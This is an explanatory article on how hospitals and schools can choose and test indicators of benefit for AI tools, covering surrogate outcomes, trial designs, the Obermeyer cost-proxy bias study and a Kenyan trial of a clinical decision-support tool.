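# Choosing measures of benefit for AI in health and education: successful outcomes, response time and labour cost

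## What benefit means and how indicators stand in for it

In 2025 Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, tested AI Consult, a program built on a large language model that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags likely errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found that expert reviewers more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records appropriate when clinicians had the tool than when they did not. The researchers did not detect a difference in how often treatment failed over the 14 days after the visit.

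The benefit of an AI tool is a change in welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and here in particular the health, learning and wellbeing of the people a service affects. Hospitals, clinics, schools and governments that deploy AI mostly choose to measure three other things: counts of successful outcomes (patients cured, pupils who learn), latency (how long people wait between a defined start, such as a request, and a defined end, such as a reply or a treatment) and labour cost (staff time and pay). Their choice affects whether a tool appears to have done good.

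Nobody can measure welfare directly, and people disagree about what it includes. When researchers in the mid-twentieth century asked 24 hospital officials how to evaluate patient care, they received 80 different criteria. Even treatment that succeeds by medical standards can leave a patient worse off. Doctors of the same period considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip in one position, but this could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or on horseback.

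So organisations use indicators, which are measurable quantities that people take as signs of welfare or of a service's quality. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes them as statistics that can serve as a "proxy or metaphor" for things nobody can measure directly. A proxy can improve when the thing it stands for does not. Test scores are a proxy for learning, for example, but a pupil who has memorised last year's answers can score higher without learning much.

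### Structure, process and outcome

The usual way of sorting indicators of quality comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. *Evaluating the quality of medical care* (Donabedian, 1966) reviewed the methods researchers then used to judge doctors' work and grouped them by whether they assess structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment, the number and qualifications of staff, and financial arrangements. Process is what staff do for the patient, from taking a history to choosing a treatment. Outcome is what then happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. Donabedian wrote about physicians, but the scheme also fits schools fairly well. There, structure includes teachers and devices, process includes lessons and feedback, and outcome is what pupils know and can do afterwards.

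Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care but urged caution in using them. Many things besides care affect whether a patient recovers. Some outcomes take decades to appear, too late to inform current decisions. Survival is the wrong measure for a disease that disables people but rarely kills them. Poor overall results also do not show where care went wrong. Process measures are available sooner and identify particular failings, but using them assumes that what the profession currently regards as good practice helps patients. Structure is the easiest to record, but its link to process and outcomes is often unknown.

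He also doubted that the division was clean. Each end in care becomes the means to the next: a radiologist's report on a scan leads to a diagnosis, the diagnosis leads to an operation, and the operation may add years of life. Researchers who cannot wait for the final result often use a surrogate outcome, an early or easy measure in place of the one that matters, such as cancers detected instead of deaths avoided. This practice is much older than AI. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18% of randomised trials in diabetes had a main outcome of direct importance to patients, such as stroke, amputation or loss of sight.

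Donabedian warned that researchers mostly judge process from the clinical record and can't easily tell whether they are rating the record or the care. That warning closely fits the Kenyan result. Good record-keeping is part of good practice, so better notes are some improvement. But a program that reads the notes and comments on them affects the record directly, so the record can improve faster than the care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes a broader point. He argues that hospitals, over decades of quality improvement, have adopted some process measures on weak evidence that they help anyone, and that studies scoring AI on making diagnoses or following guidelines risk the same mistake.

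The three common indicators fall into different parts of this scheme. Counts of successful outcomes are outcome measures if success means a patient's recovery or a pupil's later performance rather than, say, a completed session. Latency is usually a process measure, and *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* lists the timeliness of services under process. For someone in pain, though, the wait is itself a harm, so shortening it is an outcome. Labour cost is an input. Staffing belongs to structure, but the scheme doesn't really cover its price, because Donabedian deliberately left out economic efficiency. This omission matters here because a hospital can cut its labour cost by providing less care.

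Organisations use these three measures because they already have the data. Booking software records the time of every request and reply, payroll records hours and pay, and schools and hospitals keep exam results and discharge records. The figures are in units that can be compared across wards or years, and they cost almost nothing compared with a study that follows thousands of people for five years. But recorded figures can be wrong. Donabedian describes a hospital whose pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of tissue samples, when the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent.

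Each indicator also leaves out information that better record-keeping would not supply. A count of successes does not show how many of those people would have done just as well without the service. Response time does not show whether the answer was right. Labour cost does not show what staff do with the hours they save, or any work that has moved to patients, parents or pupils.

### Accuracy in place of outcomes

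Research on clinical AI often doesn't measure successful outcomes, response time or labour cost. In April 2026 Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto argued in *Nature Medicine* that few studies evaluate whether AI benefits patients. According to a summary of their argument in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, much of the literature measures how well an algorithm performs on past data or under tightly controlled conditions, where AI tends to look strong. They partly blame research funding, which may reward novelty and high scores over the slow work of checking clinical effects. They want more randomised trials, evaluation based on outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after deployment and stricter standards for reporting and regulation.

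A common score in such studies is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model separates people who have a condition from those who do not. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one nine times out of ten. The AUROC would be the same even if no doctor ever looked at the scores. Khan and colleagues add that it pools all patients, so it does not represent what any one of them gains or loses when the model is right or wrong.

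The evidence supports Wiens and Goldenberg. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed all 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*, they could link 2.5 per cent of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found three studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Research on newer systems shows the same gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical tests, while nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated cases instead of real patients' data.

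None of this proves that the devices fail to help. Studies are missing partly because nobody required them. Most AI devices reach the market by a route that compares a new product with ones already on sale, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026). Khan and colleagues would exempt INTERNIST-1, an early diagnostic program, from needing a trial on the ground that it only replaced the literature search a physician would have done. That seems too lenient, since a bad suggestion can mislead a doctor even when the doctor makes the final decision. Still, in *AI for Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) sees models across the field getting much better but having little real-world effect on patients' outcomes or costs.

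Wiens and Goldenberg's second criticism would apply even if every hospital measured outcomes. Isenegger (2026), in *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?*, summarises it as weak attribution, meaning that when outcomes improve after a hospital adopts AI, nobody can tell whether the AI caused the improvement.

### Compared with what

*Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* counts a change as an outcome only if it "can be attributed to health care". Attributing a change to a cause requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without that cause. Suppose the average wait at a clinic falls from 50 minutes to 40 after it installs an AI triage system, while waits at similar clinics without the system fall from 50 to 43 because the flu season has ended. The best estimate of the system's effect is then a reduction of three minutes, since the clinic's waits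 would probably have fallen by about seven minutes anyway.

Individual successes are a poor guide for the same reason. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". She may well be right, but no one observed what would have happened without the tool, and the story doesn't report how often it misled clinicians.

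A randomised trial provides the counterfactual by assigning people at random to receive the AI or not. The two groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and in a large trial those differences are usually small. If 30 of 500 patients in the AI group have to come back within a fortnight, against 40 of 500 in the other group, the estimated effect is a fall from 8 per cent to 6, or two percentage points. Researchers often randomise whole schools or individual clinicians instead of patients, as they did in Kenya, because a clinician cannot easily switch between working with and without the tool from one patient to the next.

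Because people do not always use the tools they are given, intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the tool. Say a school gives tutoring software to 100 pupils chosen by lot and only 40 use it. The users average 70 marks and the non-users 58, while pupils who never had access average 62. Comparing only the users with the pupils who never had access gives an apparent gain of eight marks, but keen pupils are more likely to log in and would probably have scored well anyway. All 100 pupils given the software average 62.8, a gain of 0.8. The school should expect this smaller gain if it buys the software for everybody and nothing else changes. The effect of diligent use may be larger, but this comparison cannot isolate it.

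A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Researchers calculate a 95 per cent interval using a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. In the example of the returning patients, the interval around the two-point fall runs from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 1.2, so the trial does not show whether the AI helps. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of 3.0 points to a fall of 1.0.

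The Kenyan trial had this difficulty. Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio, the odds of treatment failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. Their estimate was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are compatible with anything from a cut of nearly half in the odds of failure to a slight increase. Ranji's summary, that the process improved and the outcome did not, is therefore a little too firm. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

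Test results in education research are also hard to compare, because ten marks on one test may represent the same improvement as two on another. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The result is called an effect size. If pupils with an AI tutor average 60 and the others 57, and the SD is 15, the effect size is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 58 per cent of it. However, two studies can report very different effect sizes for the same gain in marks, because scores vary more in some groups than in others. In a group with an SD of 6, the same three-mark difference would be an effect size of 0.5 SD.

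### When an indicator becomes a target

All of this assumes that the indicator keeps its meaning while people use it, and two well-known laws describe what happens when it does not. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England, recalls how his law began in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Around 1970 he found a stable relation between the amount of money people held and their incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as a reason to drop direct limits on lending and steer the money supply through interest rates alone. The limits were removed in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits and was the measure the Bank had preferred to watch.

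Goodhart's explanation is largely that the change of policy changed how the banks behaved. Free to compete, they raised the rates they paid on large deposits until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it back. Doing so adds to the money figure without anyone buying anything. Most other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the relation almost always failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had picked as its indicator. In 1975 Goodhart wrote, in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a conference paper, that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later rewording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in a 1997 paper on British universities.

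Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, drew a similar conclusion from schools, police forces and government offices, and versions of his law go back to 1969. He held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's footnote covers only the failure of the number, but Campbell's law also covers damage to the service. In Texarkana, for example, teaching contractors who were paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to the final test, so the scores no longer showed what pupils had learned and pupils missed the lessons they should have had.

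"Law" is too strong a word for either Goodhart's or Campbell's claim. In Britain, the relation for narrow money, which the Bank was not using as its main guide, stayed stable through 1973. Campbell thought the American cost-of-living index had remained fairly reliable, even though a great deal depended on it.

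## Choosing the indicators and the comparison before deployment

If a hospital decides how to judge an AI tool only after launch, it has usually lost its best evidence, which is a record of how long paperwork took beforehand and a comparison group of clinicians working without the tool. A manager who has seen the first figures can also pick whichever looks best. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (updated in 2025) therefore advises evaluators to start while the project is still being designed.

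### Who should benefit, and how

Choosing the indicators and the comparison starts with a claim that names a group of people, a change in their lives and a date, such as "By June, Year 8 pupils will solve linear equations on their own better than they would have without the tutor". This claim is specific enough to turn out false, unlike "AI will improve outcomes in maths", which almost any figure could support.

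Different groups often want different things from the same tool. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, recommend listing each group and its goals before choosing a metric. With an AI note-taker that listens to a consultation and drafts the record, patients may want a doctor who looks at them instead of the screen, doctors may want to finish on time, and managers may want more appointments. The doctors' and managers' goals compete for the same saved time, so a hospital that fills it with extra patients cannot also count it as rest for its staff.

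The list should include people the project could leave worse off. The government guidance suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which participants imagine that the project has failed and suggest why. A teacher might suggest that pupils copied the AI tutor's answers, and a doctor that the AI note-taker added a symptom the patient had not reported and nobody noticed. Each reason could become a guardrail indicator, a measure that must not worsen beyond a stated limit, regardless of the result on the main indicator.

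### The chain from tool to benefit

A logic model sets out each link in the chain by which a tool is supposed to produce its benefit. Evaluators mark a link as shown if sound studies have tested it with a similar tool in a similar setting, and as assumed otherwise. The table sets out and marks the links for a note-taker and a homework tutor, and lists candidate indicators for each link.

| Tool | Link | Status | Candidate indicators |
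|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | Clinicians use it in most consultations | Assumed until local logs confirm it | Share of consultations with an AI draft |
| Note-taker | They spend less time on notes | Shown | Minutes spent writing and correcting notes |
| Note-taker | They use the time for patients or for rest | Assumed | Appointments offered, length of visits, work after hours |
| Note-taker | Care improves, or clinicians are less exhausted | Assumed | Patients' ratings, harmful errors, burnout scores, resignations |
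| Homework tutor | Pupils use it for homework | Assumed until local logs confirm it | Sessions per week |
| Homework tutor | They get more answers right with its help | Shown for some systems | Homework marks |
| Homework tutor | They work the problems out themselves | Assumed | Attempts made before asking for the answer |
| Homework tutor | They can solve similar problems without it | Assumed | Unaided test at the end of the topic |
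| Homework tutor | They can still do so months later, and on unfamiliar problems | Assumed | Later unaided test with new kinds of question |

The note-taker's second link has the best support. In *Ambient voice technology in health care*, Shand and Morris (2026) report from a national NHS evaluation that published studies consistently find clinicians spending less time on documentation. Few of those studies measure whether the saved time leads to safer care, happier patients or better staff retention. A doctor who saves two minutes in each of 15 consultations saves half an hour in total, but no single two-minute gap is long enough to see another patient. Shand and Morris also warn that clinicians may at first spend longer on notes because they double-check the drafts, which is why the indicator in the table includes corrections.

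How much pupils learn from the tutor depends heavily on whether they do their own thinking. A pupil who asks for each answer and copies it out gets full marks for homework and learns little. Mondal and Bhardwaj reviewed 28 cases of AI in use and concluded that educational systems which help people complete tasks often fail to improve what they remember or can apply elsewhere. A school should therefore treat the last two links as assumptions until a trial of a similar tutor has tested them.

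The chain from prediction to outcome can break at different points. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from public services. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 per cent of the patients who had it while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients in hospital, so the chain failed at the prediction. In a large employment pilot, software recommended a training or job programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored it. Wisconsin schools used a system that flagged pupils at risk of dropping out, and an observational study found little or no effect on the pupils' success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The university had tied its data to a set procedure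 for advising students, which probably explains part of the difference, though the trial alone cannot show that.

### Listing and testing the candidates

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, sorts indicators by four questions: whether the system performs as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve. An organisation needs at least one indicator for each question, because if the final outcome does not change, the earlier indicators help to show where the problem lies.

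Most lists of indicators start with whatever the software already records. In *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (2026), Maw, Pandita and Burden point out that hospital record systems hold logs of staff activity as well as patient data, but also want regular surveys of clinicians' workload and a check on costs. *To measure the real value of AI* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a framework by two emergency physicians that adds easily forgotten items, such as mental strain and the effect on staff skills. A long list does no harm at this stage, since five questions then shorten it.

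Old records offer a first check on whether an indicator tracks the target outcome. If pupils with high homework marks did no better in later exams, homework marks are useless as an indicator of learning. Better exam results among those pupils would not be enough to justify using the marks, because this is the easiest test for an indicator to pass.

The indicator should be something the tool can change by a detectable amount. If algebra makes up a tenth of the marks in the end-of-year exam, a five-mark gain in algebra (out of 100) raises the overall result by only half a mark, so the school would do better to measure algebra. Changes in rare events are also hard to detect. Where 2 in 1,000 patients die, a trial would need roughly 740,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in deaths.

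An indicator can inform a decision only if its result arrives in time. If a contract comes up for renewal in March, the results of a June exam will come too late. The organisation can then extend the contract for a short period, measure something earlier, or decide without the exam results.

**Can people improve the indicator without helping anyone?** A clinic can cut its reported response time to seconds by sending automatic acknowledgements that do not answer patients' questions. Counting only replies that settle the patient's question makes this harder, but someone then has to judge which replies do.

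Some measures leave out people who stopped using the service. A survey inside a tutoring app misses pupils who gave up on it, and the average wait for answered calls excludes people who hung up. Averages can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. The government guidance recommends planning for this, which requires a larger sample. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two equal halves of its sample as it does to detect the overall effect, if the difference is as large as the overall effect.

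### When a surrogate outcome is acceptable

Deadlines lead organisations to use surrogate outcomes. A surrogate is acceptable when the tool's effect on it predicts the tool's effect on the real outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome does not show this.

Suppose ten extra homework marks normally go with two extra exam marks, because practice helps. An AI tutor raises homework marks by 20, so the school expects exam marks to rise by four. But the tutor supplies many of the answers, and its users score six marks lower in the exam than other pupils with the same homework marks, so the net effect is a loss of two marks. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and here homework marks are the surrogate for exam marks. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the paradox can arise even when the surrogate causes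 the outcome.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases. Once you know someone's result on the surrogate, also knowing whether they had the treatment should not improve your prediction of their outcome. The tutor example fails this criterion, because two pupils who both score 80 for homework have different prospects in the exam if only one of them used the tutor. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) describes the usual check, in which researchers predict the outcome from the treatment, then add the surrogate to the calculation and see whether the treatment's separate contribution disappears.

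The check needs a trial that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, which is the kind of trial a surrogate is meant to avoid. It can therefore justify using a surrogate for a later, similar tool, but not for the first one. It can also mislead, because pupils who score 80 with a tutor's help may initially have been weaker than those who score 80 alone. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

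Tests of whether a surrogate measure can stand in for the outcome of interest can depend heavily on the method of analysis. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) applied several versions of the criteria to a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug that had not slowed patients' decline. They found little sign that the drug affected memory and thinking through amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. But some of their confidence intervals were up to 17 times as wide as others, depending on reasonable choices about what to measure and adjust for.

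An organisation that only needs to know whether a tool helps or harms can ask for less. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together are enough:

1. People with better surrogate results tend to have better outcomes.
2. The tool shifts surrogate results upwards, or at least not downwards, across their whole range.
3. Among people with the same surrogate result, those who had the tool do at least as well as those who did not.

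The third is usually the hardest to meet, and the tutor fails it. Teachers and clinicians can often check it in advance by asking whether the tool could harm people in a way the surrogate would miss. For instance, a program that finds more cancers on scans could lead many patients to have harmful treatment for cancers that would never have troubled them.

This kind of reasoning does not replace data from randomised trials. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (2026) explains that a patient's general health can affect the choice of treatment, the surrogate and the outcome, so correlations in ordinary records mislead. The US drug regulator separates "validated" surrogates from "reasonably likely" ones, which it accepts for faster approval. Some drugs approved this way later failed to show longer survival.

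Few AI tools in clinics or schools have a validated surrogate. A "reasonably likely" surrogate seems good enough for a provisional decision, such as a one-year contract with a comparison group that stays in place until the real outcome can be measured. The Center for Global Development suggests combining several early measures into a "surrogate index". The weights can come from past data on which early measures predicted the later outcome. An index may well predict better than any single measure, but it still goes wrong if the tool affects people in a way that none of the index's measures capture.

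### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Developers can also build a bad proxy into software by training it to predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care management, which gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such programs scored about 200 million Americans a year.

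The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year, without data on race, to predict the patient's total health spending in the next. Hospitals used the prediction as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically for the scheme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. But the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and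 White patients $34,059.

Both findings could be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that other barriers kept Black patients from getting care, including transport, jobs, childcare and lower trust in a health system that had often treated them worse. Patients who received less care cost less, so the program gave them lower scores and a smaller chance of extra help.

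To gauge the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a list without it, replacing healthier White patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation ranked people by illnesses they turned out to have, which no hospital could know in advance. A second experiment gives better evidence of what a buyer could have had. In it, they trained three models in the same way and changed only the label, the quantity that each model learned to predict.

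| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all spending in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting spending. Doctors' judgement had done far less to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

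The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. In this group, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. This work did not test whether the newly selected patients would gain more from the scheme. Extra nursing does not always help the sickest people most, but health systems assume it does, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

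New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019 about the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to GovTech. The company replied that the model was highly predictive of cost. The study had also found this, but objected to using cost as a measure of need.

Psychologists call what a measure is meant to capture a construct. In this case the construct was need and the proxy was spending, and the usual checks could not expose the mismatch because they also relied on spending. For example, the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. A standard fairness check might not have helped either. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can treat groups equally by such criteria and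 still predict the wrong quantity.

Researchers have since built this lesson into their tools. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) has users check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a way to compare possible labels on a small sample before training a full model, and demonstrates it on 1,024 patients. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical AI before use, requires that a measure of need not depend on the label or the data used to create it, that a clinician be able to defend the measure, and that it come from outside the model's input data. If no available measure qualifies, the hospital can consider the results of the check but cannot use them to clear the model. By this standard, blood pressure and blood sugar readings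 are better evidence in the Obermeyer case than counts of diagnoses, because the program's inputs included diagnosis codes and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

### Fixing the main outcome, the guardrails and the analysis

The organisation picks one main outcome from the remaining indicators. If it tested ten independent indicators for a tool that has no effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40 per cent. A school might choose scores on an algebra test in June, set by someone other than the supplier and taken without AI help. A hospital that bought an AI note-taker to reduce the strain on its doctors might choose their burnout scores after six months.

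Each guardrail needs a numerical limit as well as a named indicator. The hospital could decide that the share of notes with a serious error must not rise by more than one percentage point. If a trial finds a rise of 0.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 1.5, the tool has not passed, because the interval includes rises above the limit. Many evaluations would report this result as "no significant difference", but a small enough trial will produce that result for almost any harm.

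The written plan should also state whose results count, when staff will measure them, how analysts will handle data from people who drop out, which subgroups they will examine, and the smallest gain that would justify the price. Analysts should use intention-to-treat analysis by default. If the plan relies on a surrogate measure, it should give the evidence for it. Publishing the plan before the first results lets outsiders see any later changes. Staff should take baseline measurements before the launch.

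### Choosing the comparison

Before choosing a design, the organisation has to decide what to compare the tool with. The Center for Global Development notes that the alternative to an AI product may be a simpler chatbot, a human teacher, a paper form or nothing. A school that would otherwise hire a teaching assistant should compare an AI tutor with the assistant. Public agencies without a predictive model select people using eligibility rules and staff judgement, not at random. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual".

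Software is fairly easy to randomise because an administrator can switch it on for some people and not others. The unit randomised might be a clinician, a class or a day, as in an NHS X-ray trial that randomised by day. Larger units give less precise estimates. Pupils in one class share a teacher and resemble each other, so 20 classes of 25 do not provide 500 independent results. If 15 per cent of the variation in scores lies between classes, those 500 pupils give about as much information as 109 pupils randomised one by one.

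In a staggered roll-out, every site eventually gets the tool, in a random order. Each month, analysts compare sites that have the tool with sites still waiting, so that they do not mistake a general improvement over the year for an effect of the tool. This design suits organisations that have already promised the tool to everyone, although the comparison ends when the last site joins. Where everyone already has access, the government guidance suggests choosing people at random to receive encouragement to use the tool, such as a training session, and comparing them with people who did not receive it.

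Without randomisation, the strongest common option is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at sites without the tool from the change at sites with it. A study of AI scribes in five health systems used this method, as did the earlier example of the clinic whose waits fell after the flu season. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Analysts cannot prove this, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts over several earlier periods. Where a score decides who gets help, they can also compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, but this estimates the effect only for people near the cut-off.

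In a simple before-and-after comparison, every change over the period counts as an effect of the tool. Liu and colleagues cite comparisons of this kind in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced a sepsis-warning system. These results are encouraging, but other improvements in care could have contributed. Organisations also tend to buy tools after unusually bad months, when results often return to normal anyway.

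Volunteers, learning effects and spillover, meaning effects on people outside the group that has the tool, trouble each design differently.

| Design | Volunteers | Learning effects | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising clinicians | The comparison is fair, but the result may hold only for people as keen as the volunteers | A short trial captures beginners' performance, or enthusiasm that later fades | Colleagues copy new habits, which shrinks the measured effect |
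| Randomising classes or clinics | Sites that agree to take part may be better run than most | As for clinicians | Smaller, because whole groups stay apart |
| Randomising days | The same staff work on both kinds of day, so keenness does not bias the comparison | Skills that staff gain or lose on AI days affect the other days too | A backlog cleared on one day shortens the next day's queue |
| Staggered roll-out in random order | Chance, not keenness, decides who starts early | Early sites have more practice than late ones, so the average mixes beginners with experienced users | Waiting sites may copy early ones or put off other improvements |
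| Difference-in-differences | Keen sites may already have been improving faster, which inflates the effect | Results depend on how long after the launch analysts measure | Copying at comparison sites shrinks the effect |
| Before and after | Early users' gains may not carry over to everyone else | Staff who would have improved anyway make the tool look better | No comparison group can absorb it, but effects on people outside the service go unseen |

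Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. If an AI triage system shortens the wait by ten minutes for half the patients in a queue and lengthens it by ten minutes for the other half, comparing the two halves gives an effect of 20 minutes, although the average wait has not changed. Randomising whole clinics avoids this error because all the patients in a queue are then in the same group.

Suppliers may replace an AI tool's underlying model partway through a trial. The Center for Global Development recommends testing a single frozen version, or a small number of labelled ones, and keeping some people without the tool throughout. Freezing the version gives a clear result, but the product may be out of date by the time the results are reported. A hospital that will receive every update anyway may prefer to allow updates during the trial and record their dates. It would then learn the average effect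 of several versions, but little about any one of them.

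## Counting successful outcomes in health care

After choosing a main outcome and a comparison, a hospital still has to define exactly what it will count. Any count of successes or failures needs an event, a denominator (the people who could have had the event), a time window, and someone to decide whether the event took place. For example, "recovered from pneumonia" is too vague to count, but a hospital could count patients who are "alive, at home and off antibiotics 30 days after diagnosis, among all adults diagnosed at the clinic, according to a nurse who phones them".

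A count of successful outcomes can mislead if the denominator, the time window or the way outcomes are judged is poorly chosen. If the denominator is patients who attend a follow-up appointment, it leaves out those who died or went to another hospital. A window of three days misses an infection that returns after a week, while a window of a year includes illnesses unrelated to the visit. Deciding whether a clinician missed a diagnosis takes more judgement than recording a death, and a reviewer who knows whose care involved the AI may judge that care more kindly or more harshly. Trials therefore try to keep reviewers "blind", meaning unaware of whose care involved the tool.

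The risk difference is the share of people who have an event in one group minus the share in the other. If treatment fails for 5 per cent of patients without a tool and 4 per cent with it, the risk difference is one percentage point. Dividing 1 by that difference (1 ÷ 0.01) gives the number needed to treat, which here means clinicians have to use the tool with 100 patients to prevent one failure. A supplier could also call this a 20 per cent reduction in failures. A fall from 0.05 to 0.04 per cent is the same relative reduction, but the number needed to treat is then 10,000.

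### The AI Consult trial

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult used carefully developed definitions. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, across 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. 52 officers had the tool switched on and 51 had it switched off. The trial enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which clinicians could ignore or copy into the record.

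The event was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two family doctors from a panel of six, also blinded, then judged each reported event independently, and a third settled disagreements. The denominator excluded people who needed emergency care on arrival and people on planned visits such as vaccinations, so the result does not cover them.

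Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The odds ratio of 0.77 given earlier (interval 0.55 to 1.08) adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. If that estimate is right, it would mean about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, or a number needed to treat of 200.

The improvement in the notes was much clearer. The panel reviewed 2,000 records, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74 per cent higher for the diagnosis, 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan and 68 per cent higher for completeness. Patient satisfaction and median consultation time (11 minutes) were the same in both groups.

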